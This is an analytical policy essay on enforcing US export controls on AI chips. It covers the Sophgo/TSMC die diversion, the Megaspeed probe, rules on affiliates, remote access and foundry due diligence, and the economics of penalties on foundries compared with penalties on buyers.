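Forfeiture would achieve much less against Sophgo, because the dies are in China and the money went to TSMC. Prosecutors could try to seize Sophgo's assets in the United States or a friendly country, but nobody has reported that Sophgo has assets there worth seizing.

### Singapore's fraud case

Many intermediaries are in countries that do not enforce US export controls, such as Singapore. Singapore's prosecutors can still act if a company lied to get the goods. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about who would use the servers. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The transactions were worth about $390 million.

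With fraud charges, prosecutors don't have to calculate a chip's performance or apply American law, because the crime is the lie to the supplier. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, as it is under ECRA. But the charge fails if the supplier knew the truth or the buyer never made a false statement about the final user. Fraud law also protects the supplier rather than US national security, so a court might consider the harm slight if the supplier got its full price.

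The same approach could apply to the foundry route. Sophgo and PowerAIR both had companies in Singapore, and a false declaration to TSMC by either one might count as fraud there. Singapore has not announced such a case, and no public document shows what either company told TSMC.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Officials can take a long time to choose a measure, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, shows. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side but had announced no charges by early December 2026. This timeline comes from the two departments' joint statement,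 which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) analyses.

BIS did not list Megaspeed until November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, although it had listed Sophgo within three months. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, in a letter on 15 November, accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. Investigators often have a good reason to wait, because a public listing can prompt a suspect to destroy evidence. That reason is weaker here, since Megaspeed must have known about the investigation once agents had questioned its chief executive.

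Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed had some of the effect of a listing, but it bound only Nvidia. Another company could still lawfully resell Nvidia chips to Megaspeed in Singapore if it had no reason to suspect diversion. When BIS has enough evidence for a listing and the suspect already knows about the inquiry, I see little benefit in leaving those sales legal.

### New companies and the 50 percent rule

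One weakness of all these measures is that they apply to named companies or people. A smuggler can register a new company within days, while even a fast listing takes months. Checking a company's age doesn't always help. Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 but left it inactive until October 2024, when he began buying chips, so on paper it was a ten-year-old Texas business.

A banned company is harder to replace on the foundry route, because a new customer has to persuade the foundry to accept it, pay millions of dollars for a set of 7-nanometre masks and wait months for the first wafers. If it submits the same layout as a banned customer, the foundry can spot the match. Listing Sophgo was therefore probably more useful than listing a reseller of the same size would have been.

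BIS's main measure against new companies is the Affiliates Rule, now suspended, which covers firms at least half owned by listed parties. Kharon explains that listed parties' stakes are added together, so the rule covers a firm if one listed company owns 35 percent of it and another owns 15 percent. If that firm owns half of another company, the rule covers that company too, even though the listed owners' combined economic stake in it is only 25 percent. The rule also requires a licence when a seller knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't establish how much.

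The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) paused the Affiliates Rule that November, and the bureau has since extended the pause by two months. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the deal behind the pause, in which Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. Even during the pause, supplying an unlisted subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent would probably break the law.

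The rule would not have exposed Sophgo in 2023, because no published ownership record names Huawei as a shareholder. Even today it would not cover Bitmain merely because Bitmain and Sophgo share a co-founder. The rule extends only from listed owners to their subsidiaries, so it does not cover a listed company's parents, and it covers sister companies only if listed parties own at least half of them. It also does not cover companies that a listed company controls without owning. For example, a listed company could lend money to an employee's cousin, who sets up a shell company and officially owns all of it.

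The 50 percent rule therefore works best against large groups that publish their ownership and have reputations to protect. With it, BIS would not have to list every Sophgo subsidiary by name, as it tried to do in January 2025. Listing by name is error-prone. In the January notice, one company appears as Chengdu Suanfeng in the explanation and as Chengdu Suanze in the list itself.

### Buyers who rent the chips

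When Chinese companies rent chips abroad, the Remote Access Rule makes the licence requirement depend on who buys or uses the computing power, even if the buyer or user never owns a chip.

The first is BIS's reading of its 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's view that the control applies when a Chinese company buys the chips directly or indirectly, wherever they go. It also applies when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. A Chinese firm can't avoid the control by paying a Malaysian company to own the servers on its behalf.

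The second part is the new limit of 12 million TPP, which applies if a supplier knows that a data centre exceeds it or will exceed it. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, each with 72 chips, would exceed this limit. BIS adds together data centres that work as a single pool, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

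The two tests catch different buyers:

- A data centre has 1,000 H200s, and a Chinese tenant uses 600 of them. The tenant has access to about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit, but it uses 60 percent of the capacity. On BIS's reading, the 2023 control applies.
- A data centre has 10,000 H200s, and a Chinese tenant uses 1,000. That is only 10 percent of the capacity but about 15.8 million TPP, so the new control applies.

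Chip sellers have to ask a foreign data centre how it checks its own customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt. This avoids part of the problem with the Entity List, because a new shell company has to answer questions before anyone has listed it, although it can still get through by lying convincingly.

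The rule has some gaps. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because nobody exports the chips in them. It exempts computing power that a Chinese company uses only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products, as long as someone files a report. But a supplier can't easily check whether a tenant is also training other models on the same chips. A Chinese company could also rent smaller amounts from several unrelated data centres, keeping each rental below both limits.

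BIS tells companies to report themselves if they violated the 2023 control as BIS interprets it, even for transactions before November 2026. I expect a company accused over those earlier transactions to argue that it had no fair warning, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export. BIS has a much better case against conduct since 19 November 2026.

### China's countermeasures

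China can punish companies for obeying US restrictions. Its unreliable entity list, created in 2020, covers foreign companies that cut off normal business with Chinese firms in ways Beijing considers discriminatory. China's commerce ministry can bar listed companies from trading with or investing in China. Rules from January 2021 let the ministry order companies not to comply with certain foreign laws. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, lets a Chinese company sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions against it.

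Beijing has used these powers in disputes over Huawei's chips. When BIS warned against using Ascend processors anywhere in the world in May 2025, the commerce ministry responded that anyone who enforced or helped to enforce the American measure could be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In October 2025 it put TechInsights on the unreliable entity list, days after Bloomberg reported the firm's findings about foreign parts in the Ascend 910C. TechInsights was apparently listed for providing information, since it had not refused to supply anyone. The listing could deter other firms that investigate Huawei's supply chain.

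A supplier with business in both countries may therefore have to choose which law to break. Most foreign chip companies comply with US law, because losing American technology would stop their production, whereas a Chinese penalty usually costs them part of their sales. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo despite these Chinese laws. The threat of Chinese penalties matters more for companies that earn most of their money in China, and for decisions where suppliers have some discretion, such as whether to drop a customer that BIS hasn't listed. A supplier can reduce the risk by citing a commercial reason for dropping the customer, but then other suppliers don't learn that the customer looked suspicious.

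Beijing has responded most effectively by pressuring the US government instead of individual companies. By restricting rare earths, it persuaded Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule for every listed company. China has also suspended its April 2025 restrictions on 16 American companies on its export control list and 11 on its unreliable entity list, and it extended that suspension for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026). After the announcement of the Megaspeed investigation, China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures", according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore's Megaspeed*. The Chinese and American suspensions both expire around 10 January 2027, so blocking Huawei or listing another large Chinese buyer before then would be a considerable risk for Washington.

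## Comparing penalties on foundries with penalties on buyers

A penalty for one diversion can also deter later ones, depending on how much the foundry or buyer stands to gain, how likely the government is to catch it, and how much it would then lose. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how these factors affect decisions to break the law, and their work provides a way to compare a fine on TSMC with measures against Sophgo or Huawei.

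### The economics of deterrence

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated breaking the law as an economic choice in which people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from their alternatives. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so for someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, a 5 percent chance of a $10,000 fine deters as much as a certain fine of $500.

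Raising a fine costs the government almost nothing, whereas catching more offenders takes investigators and courts. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to punish very few of them and fine those few heavily. In his model, certainty of punishment matters more than severity only for offenders who enjoy risk, although many judges believe it matters more in general. BIS can raise fines only so far, because its fine for a large order usually can't exceed twice the order's value. Once it seeks the maximum, it can deter more violations only by catching more of them.

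Punishments also differ in how much they hurt people other than the offender. Becker pointed out that a fine only moves money from the offender to the public, while prison also costs the taxpayers who fund it. A full denial order on TSMC would be an extreme case of harm to others.

A penalty deters less when the offender can't pay all of it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. That person will treat it as a liability of $30,000, and so will take too little care and too many risks. Huawei is rich, but most of its wealth is in China, where an American court can't take it, so a fine deters Huawei only up to the value of the assets the court can reach.

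The law can also punish a third party, such as an accountant or a lawyer, who didn't commit the main wrong but could have prevented it by refusing to take part. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called this gatekeeper liability. A foundry fits the description well because a die can't be diverted if foundries refuse to make it.

Kraakman (1998) added in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, that gatekeeping works against deliberate wrongdoers only if they can't easily go to another gatekeeper. If one server distributor turns a smuggler away, the smuggler can try another, but very few foundries can make 7-nanometre chips. If TSMC had refused the Sophgo order, Huawei's obvious alternative would have been SMIC, and American officials doubted that SMIC could make enough.

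### A foundry that knows about the diversion

Suppose a foundry knowingly accepts $500 million of orders meant for a restricted company and makes $200 million in profit, which matches TSMC's overall margin of about 40 percent. Assume also that the foundry is indifferent to risk and that a fine is the only consequence it could face. The fine deters the foundry if the amount multiplied by the chance of paying it is more than $200 million. The chance of paying is lower than the chance of discovery because BIS also has to prove its case.

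The table shows how high the chance has to be for two fines and three levels of profit.

| Profit on the orders | With a $1 billion fine | With a $150 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million | 12.5% | 83% |
| $200 million | 20% | Impossible |
| $300 million | 30% | Impossible |

If a foundry makes a $200 million profit on an order, a $150 million fine can't deter it even if BIS catches every violation, because the foundry still keeps $50 million. With the legal maximum fine of twice the order's value, the foundry expects to break even when its chance of being fined is half its profit margin, whatever the size of the order. At a 40 percent margin, that chance is 20 percent. The bill that would raise the maximum to four times the order's value would cut it to 10 percent.

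A fine deters less the later it is paid. If the foundry pays four years after the sale and discounts future money at 8 percent a year, a $1 billion fine is equivalent to $735 million paid at the time of the sale. The chance of paying would then have to be 27 percent to deter the sale.

But TSMC has much more to lose than a fine. In GZERO Media's *US takes a close look at TSMC and Huawei*, Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University, said it would be surprising if TSMC had knowingly supplied Huawei, and noted that the company was due to receive $6.6 billion from the US government for its Arizona factories. If TSMC had expected discovery to cost it that whole sum, about a 3 percent chance of being caught would have been enough to cancel out a profit of $200 million. Knowingly selling to Huawei would therefore have been a very bad bet, so it is more useful to ask how a fine affects a foundry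 that doesn't know its chips are being diverted.

### A foundry that a customer deceives

A deceived foundry decides how much to spend on checking its customers, not whether to break the law. In Shavell's model, a company chooses the level of care that minimizes the cost of its precautions plus the liability it still expects to face.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a $500 million order is secretly for a restricted company. If the fraud gets past the foundry, BIS has a 30 percent chance of discovering it and imposing a fine. Suppose also that the foundry can sell the same factory time to someone else if it refuses the order. The costs and success rates of the checks below are invented to show how the choice works. The last three columns give the cost of the checks plus the expected fine.

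| Checks | Cost | Chance that a fraud succeeds | $150 million fine | $300 million fine | $1 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100% | $4.5 million | $9 million | $30 million |
| Compare the layout with the declared performance | $1 million | 50% | $3.3 million | $5.5 million | $16 million |
| Also verify the final user | $5 million | 20% | $5.9 million | $6.8 million | $11 million |
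| Also audit the customer on site | $20 million | 10% | $20.5 million | $20.9 million | $23 million |

With a fine of $150 million or $300 million, the foundry does best to spend only $1 million on precautions. Verifying the final user becomes worthwhile only when the fine passes about $445 million, and even a $1 billion fine doesn't justify the site audits. A larger fine can therefore make an honest foundry more careful, although each further precaution prevents less fraud per dollar.

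These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the foundry would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives offenders a stronger incentive to take care when they can't pay for all the harm, because enough care removes the liability instead of only making it less likely. The legal cap on fines would similarly leave some of the harm unpaid for if the harm to US security exceeds twice the value of the order.

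If BIS promised not to fine any foundry that had spent the $5 million on verifying the final user, the foundry in the example would choose those checks once the fine passed about $270 million, instead of $445 million. BIS can do something like this without changing the law, by giving a lot of credit for good checks when it sets a penalty.

A foundry with spare capacity has less reason to check for fraud, because catching it also loses the foundry $200 million in profit that no other customer would replace. Under strict liability with a $300 million fine, its cheapest policy is to check nothing, which costs it $9 million on average. Even the $1 million check would cost $15.5 million once we include the profit it expects to lose. This is a realistic worry, since some 7-nanometre factories had spare capacity in 2023. BIS partly addresses it by treating a foundry's deliberate ignorance as evidence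 of knowledge, which exposes the foundry to a much larger penalty.

### A buyer beyond the reach of American courts

The calculation is different for Huawei. Suppose it gains $1,000 from each of 2.9 million dies, or $2.9 billion in total, and the United States has a 2 percent chance of convicting it over the dies and collecting $1 billion. The expected penalty is $20 million, less than 1 percent of the gain. To deter Huawei at those odds, the fine would have to be $145 billion, more than its 2024 sales.

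Better detection would barely help, because TechInsights has already found the diverted dies. The difficulty is proving Huawei's part in the diversion and then penalizing the company. Another Entity List entry would add nothing to the restrictions Huawei already faces.

The 2 percent figure could be too low, since Huawei does business in many countries and defended itself in the Brooklyn case. But even a 20 percent chance would mean an expected penalty of only $200 million, about 7 percent of the assumed gain.

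Sophgo had more to lose when it placed its orders, because it was a real chip designer that depended on TSMC. The threat of a listing could have deterred it if it thought discovery was likely. BIS has since listed Sophgo, so that threat can no longer deter it.

A shell company has no other business to protect. If it earns a $50 million commission on the orders and its owner can replace it for $10 million, including the cost of new masks and the delay, the owner comes out $40 million ahead even if BIS is certain to list the company.

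Putting a buyer on the Entity List can be worthwhile even if it deters nobody. Becker noted that prison reduces crime partly because prisoners can't commit offences outside. Listing has a similar effect on a company like Sophgo, which can no longer order from TSMC whether or not it fears another penalty.

### Whether penalties have changed companies' behaviour

Most of the evidence concerns OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. Early and Peterson's *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (2022) found that OFAC's enforcement actions reduced American trade with sanctioned countries between 2003 and 2015. This suggests that companies notice when the government punishes others. But total trade includes lawful sales, so part of the fall may have come from companies giving up legal business.

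*Sanctions, reputational losses and salience* (Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley, 2026) examines share prices after 77 OFAC penalties on listed financial companies. It measures reputational loss, the fall in a company's market value beyond its legal costs. When the public was searching for OFAC online unusually often, a penalty above the median was followed by a reputational loss of 1.1 times the fine within one trading day and 6.2 times within nine. When few people were searching, there was no such loss, even for the largest fines.

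If we apply the lower multiple to TSMC, a $150 million fine would cost it $315 million in all. A 63 percent chance of paying that much would then be enough to deter a foundry that stood to make $200 million from a knowing violation. The fine alone could never deter such a foundry, because the profit is larger, but with enough publicity it might. The multiple may not apply to TSMC, though, because OFAC announced its penalties without warning, while investors have known about the TSMC investigation since 2024 and have read about a possible $1 billion fine since April 2025. TSMC's share price may already reflect much of the bad news.

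Companies also seem to spend more on compliance than fines alone would justify. Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that the average American financial company spent $11.1 million on compliance in 2022, while OFAC's average fine for such companies was $3.3 million. The comparison is rough, because much of that spending also served to prevent money laundering. Still, it fits the surveys cited in *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations*, in which companies consistently put their reputation ahead of possible fines.

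*How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action* (Olson 2026) argues that OFAC gets more deterrence from each action by pursuing highly visible companies, or "whales". An agency with few staff may therefore do best to pursue such companies. TSMC would be the biggest whale in the chip industry, and Samsung and Intel would study any settlement it reached closely.

These studies support the idea that a well-publicised penalty makes other sellers more careful, but they don't show how large the penalty has to be. None of them measures how chip companies respond to BIS, and none covers a company whose customer deceived it. They also provide little evidence about buyers such as Huawei, because the companies studied had American business to lose.

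### The case for punishing the foundry

TSMC is within reach of American law, can easily pay a large fine, and can refuse an order before production starts. No buyer in the Sophgo case meets all three conditions. TSMC also sees the layout of every die it makes, so a penalty can make it use information that BIS doesn't have.

Senior officials favour large penalties on sellers in general. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised much larger fines in 2025, he complained that some people were making money by helping those who want to destroy the American way of life, according to Claims Journal. When Applied Materials settled in 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, warned that exporters must follow the law or "face stiff penalties", as quoted in Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026). Lutnick's complaint describes a company that knows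 whom it is supplying, as Applied Materials did, so it is a weaker argument for imposing the maximum fine on a company that was lied to.

Members of Congress focus more on what foundries should do before they ship chips. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes John Moolenaar's request that BIS enforce foundries' existing duty to check their customers. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two senators, one from each party, asked for tighter rules to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A lawmaker can support both requests without wanting a $1 billion fine on TSMC.

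Fining a company for believing a lie can seem unjust and can also be pointless. According to Kraakman's survey, liability is unlikely to reduce harm if the company can't monitor the person who causes it. A foundry is unlikely to be able to trace a die through several resellers to Huawei, but it can compare a layout with the performance the customer declared and ask why a small designer needs millions of large AI chips. A penalty should therefore depend mainly on how well the foundry made these checks.

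There is also an argument for fining even a careful foundry. If risky orders sometimes lead to a fine, the foundry will charge more for them or accept fewer. A foundry that can't be fined once it has completed the required checks has no such incentive, even when it still doubts a customer. Taking some or all of its profit on the diverted dies would preserve some of that incentive without treating the foundry as an accomplice.

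Heavy fines could discourage companies from reporting their own violations. According to Kraakman's survey, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argues that strict liability can discourage a company from monitoring its own staff, because anything it finds may be used against it. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke raises a similar concern about the case of Exyte, which BIS fined even though the company had reported its own violations. BIS had previously closed nearly all such cases with a warning letter or no action. If BIS becomes harsher, the firm expects more companies to handle violations internally instead of reporting them.

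Suppose a foundry discovers on its own that an intermediary has diverted $500 million of its dies, and that BIS has a 30 percent chance of finding out if the foundry says nothing. Under the penalty guidelines, if the foundry reports the diversion and the case is not egregious, the base penalty is at most $250 million. If it says nothing and BIS finds out, the base penalty is $500 million, so the expected cost of silence is $150 million, less than the cost of reporting. But if BIS treats the cover-up as egregious and asks for $1 billion, the expected cost of silence rises to $300 million, and reporting becomes cheaper.

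BIS can fine deceived foundries and still get reports from them, as long as it punishes concealment far more heavily than an honest mistake. Arlen and Kraakman have proposed similar mixed systems, which keep some strict liability but reduce the penalty for companies that monitor and report. The Sophgo case is a poor test of whether fines discourage reporting, because TechInsights had already found the die and TSMC couldn't have expected to keep it secret.

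A foundry that fears penalties may also turn away lawful customers. A fine is less likely to cause this than it first appears, because the maximum scales with the size of the order. If the foundry's profit margin is 40 percent and there is a 30 percent chance that BIS punishes a diversion, even the maximum fine makes an order unprofitable only if the foundry thinks the customer is more than 67 percent likely to be diverting the chips. Most lawful customers fall well below that threshold.

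The cost of the checks is a bigger threat to small customers. A $1 million check uses up all the profit on a $2.5 million order, so a start-up with an unusual design may struggle to find a foundry willing to investigate it. BIS could reduce this problem by expecting fewer checks on orders too small to matter much to a company like Huawei, as long as foundries count repeat orders and orders from related customers together.

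Foundries held back lawful orders in November 2026, after the Remote Access Rule took effect. The Straits Times reports that Chinese designers will mostly have to use much older 28 or 40 nanometre processes. TSMC also paused shipments to some designers outside China, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). A source feared that the delays would hurt start-ups in several Asian countries.

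Phone chips were affected too. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* cites an industry insider who expects BIS to approve licences for them, but only after delays that could disrupt production. These pauses followed a rule change, so they aren't evidence of how foundries would react to a fine. They show that foundries will quickly stop lawful shipments when they are unsure what the law allows.

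### The case for punishing the buyers

The buyers lied and received the chips. Xiaomeng Lu, head of the technology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media in 2024 that Huawei should be the one to receive "severe penalties" if it had obtained the chips illegally and TSMC proved it had followed the rules. She was almost certain this would happen. As of early December 2026, no US agency has announced a penalty on Huawei over the dies.

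Lu's view of who is to blame is persuasive, but it assumes that TSMC followed all the rules. A foundry can be deceived about Huawei and still break the rule on AI chips, as TSMC probably did after November 2023. In that case, Huawei's greater guilt is a reason to reduce TSMC's penalty, but not necessarily to drop it.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that penalties on gatekeepers are justified only if adding them to direct penalties on wrongdoers prevents more harm for the money than other approaches would. That test is hard to meet when the wrongdoer is an American company with assets and managers in the United States, but much easier when the wrongdoer is in China, where direct penalties achieve so little.

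Buyers on the resale route are easier to punish because many of them live or work in the United States. A fine may not deter a broker who has modest savings but can make millions from a single shipment. This is Shavell's problem in its original form, and prison is one solution. Kraakman's survey cites a similar argument for prosecuting employees, since an employer can do little more than dismiss them. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, two of the defendants worked against their own company's controls, and the threat of losing their jobs didn't stop them.

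Shell companies cost little to replace, so measures against buyers deter more when they target the people and money behind them, as in Operation Gatekeeper. An imprisoned broker can't run another shell company, and a customer in China who has lost an advance payment may hesitate to make another.

This works less well on the foundry route, because nobody has publicly identified a person in the Sophgo case whom American agents could arrest. But a new shell company also has to get past the foundry's checks. Once a company is listed, the foundry can check new orders for its name and chip layout, and has a reason to do so because it could be fined.

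### Matching the measure to the company

| Foundry or buyer | Measure | Argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry that knew | Maximum fine and criminal charges | A smaller fine may leave the crime profitable unless BIS catches most violations |
| Foundry that ignored red flags | Fine well above its profit, plus outside audits | Otherwise it may save money by not looking |
| Foundry deceived despite good checks | Warning, or a fine no larger than its profit | Credit for care encourages better checks and honest reporting |
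| Foundry whose lawful customer's chips were later smuggled | No penalty | It couldn't have stopped the resale by refusing a suspicious order |
| Intermediary with a real business | Entity List or denial order | It has lawful suppliers to lose |
| Shell company | Prosecution of its owners, seizure of money, or blocking sanctions | The company itself costs little to replace |
| Reseller or corrupt employee within reach of a court | Prison and forfeiture | Fines alone can't exceed what the person is able to pay |
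| Restricted end user in China | Controls on its suppliers, and fines where it has assets abroad | The expected penalty is tiny compared with the value of the chips |

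## Making foundries check their customers before shipping

When TSMC took Sophgo's orders, US rules required it to investigate suspicious customers but gave it few fixed tests for spotting them. BIS added such tests in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025, the same day BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. Foundries had until 31 January to comply.

The main earlier test was the red flag for chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. The new tests therefore rely on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which are harder to fake than a customer's performance figures. The foundry can confirm the transistor count with the packaging firm.

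### What a foundry has to check

The rule applies when a foundry or packaging firm wants to ship a logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process. The company must presume that the chip is a data-centre AI chip under ECCN 3A090.a, the strictest part of the control, whatever the customer says. This presumption covers a very wide range of products, including most recent phone processors.

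A foundry can overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

1. The chip's designer has "approved" or "authorised" status.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, and attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging firm on BIS's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

The 30 billion limit applies to chips with or without high-bandwidth memory. For chips without it, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028. The company estimates the count from each die's area, as under the earlier red flag, then adds up all the dies in the package, so a customer can't get under the limit by splitting a processor into several dies in the same package.

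Approved designers have passed a US government review. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau can't apply, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information. Approved designers' chips are still subject to export controls. Nvidia's H200 is still a 3A090.a chip, for example, but TSMC can rely on Nvidia's figures when it classifies Nvidia's weaker chips.

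Authorised designers have not gone through that review. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in groups A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and partners such as Japan, South Korea and Germany. Neither they nor their ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country, and they must agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

BIS meant authorised status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would also have had to apply for approval, and its status would have expired 180 days after it applied. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. A designer that applies on that day would keep its status until late June 2027.

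The foundry's paperwork includes a vetting form for each authorised designer. The form covers whether the company looks genuine, whether it or anyone else in the transaction is on a US list of restricted parties, and whether there are general warning signs, such as a freight forwarder as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. Any "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag, which it has to investigate before going ahead.

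Each quarter, the foundry sends BIS the form, the designer's contact details, and the name and quantity of each product that is a 3A090.a chip or is presumed to be one under the rule. The report is due a month after the quarter ends. BIS made foundries responsible for reporting because very few companies can make such chips, so a few reports cover many more designers.

### Sophgo's order under the new tests

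Suppose Sophgo had placed its order in February 2025 and BIS had not put it on the Entity List. The die uses a 7-nanometre process, so TSMC would have had to presume that it was a controlled AI chip. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not have been an approved or authorised designer. The die has an estimated 43 to 61 billion transistors, so nobody could truthfully have attested that it had fewer than 30 billion. A Chinese firm probably packaged the die, so no approved company could have made the attestation anyway.

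TSMC would have needed a licence, and BIS would probably have refused it. TSMC wouldn't have had to work out whether Sophgo was lying about the clock speed, because none of these tests depends on the customer's own performance figures.

The rule works less well for smaller chips. At 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a 7-nanometre die has fewer than 30 billion transistors if its area is below about 330 square millimetres, half that of the Huawei die. If it matched the Huawei die's estimated performance density of 9.4, its TPP would be about 3,100. A data-centre chip like this would still fall under 3A090.a, which covers chips that exceed both a TPP of 1,600 and a performance density of 5.92. BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a chip under the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip, but this example suggests that a customer could design one. Shipping it to China without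 a licence would be illegal, because attesting to the transistor count only removes the presumption. But the foundry would again have to judge the customer's claims about performance.

The transistor limit also wouldn't have stopped the alleged Faraday scheme, because a cheap 16-nanometre die has few transistors, no matter how much memory sits beside it.

A restricted company could also use a front company in Taiwan or Japan that hides its Chinese parent. The front company could then pass as an authorised designer, which would allow the foundry to accept its performance figures. The quarterly reports are the main protection against this. If Sophgo bought 2.9 million dies between January 2023 and October 2024, it received about 135,000 a month. A front company that started receiving dies at that rate on 1 February would have about 540,000 by 31 May, when the first report covering it would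 be due. That report would show BIS an unfamiliar designer buying some 400,000 large dies in its first quarter, and BIS could step in. This would be late, but still sooner than in Sophgo's case, where orders ran for nearly two years before TechInsights found the die.

### How the rule lost its licence requirement

The presumption governs how a foundry classifies a chip, but not which destinations require a licence. BIS relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for that. The rule, a Biden administration regulation published a day earlier, would have required a licence to send 3A090.a chips to any country.

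On 13 May 2025, two days before that requirement was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS left the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in place but would not enforce the licence requirement that gave it most of its force.

Foundries still needed a licence to supply China or a company headquartered there, but there was a gap for customers elsewhere. If a new company in Singapore had ordered a large AI die and named no Chinese owner, TSMC would have needed a licence under the original plan, so BIS could have looked into the company before any dies left Taiwan. After May 2025, TSMC still had to presume that the die was an AI chip, but BIS was not enforcing any rule that required a licence to send it to Singapore. The shipment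 would still be illegal if the company secretly belonged to a Chinese group, but TSMC no longer had to ask BIS first.

A year later, members of Congress began pressing BIS to fix this. In June 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked for tighter foundry rules. BIS had already issued guidance on 31 May confirming that companies with Chinese headquarters needed a licence wherever they received the chips, and it followed this with answers to frequently asked questions on 17 June.

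In a 17 July letter posted on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained to BIS head Jeffrey Kessler that neither document mentioned foundries. BIS had first posted the June document under a filename beginning "fdd-faqs", apparently short for "Foundry Due Diligence", then renamed it "May-31-FAQ" without explanation. Warren also cited a Politico report that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers. The filename and the report suggest that BIS considered closing the gap in June and decided against it, though a filename is weak evidence.

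Kessler had testified to a House committee three days before Warren wrote. By her account, he said that a chipmaker would violate US controls by providing advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company, but did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. He was right about front companies, but banning sales to them didn't solve the problem, because a front company succeeds only when the foundry fails to recognise it. A licence requirement forces the foundry to involve the government before anyone knows whether the customer is a front.

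John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China wrote to Kessler on 6 August, supporting BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren called the result a "loophole" and thought that the licence requirement had gone, so foundries could again supply unvetted companies outside China. Moolenaar called it an "ambiguity" and thought that the requirement could still apply to foundries and that many companies already read the law that way. He wanted BIS to confirm this before a foundry used the other reading as "cover against any future enforcement actions".

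Moolenaar's worry about enforcement was reasonable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, so it could argue that a foundry still needed a licence before then. But when BIS withdrew the rule, it said the rule had "never been enforced". A foundry that shipped to a genuine Singapore designer during those 18 months could argue strongly that BIS had told it no licence was necessary. BIS would have a much better case if the customer turned out to have Chinese headquarters, because the 2023 requirement remained in force throughout.

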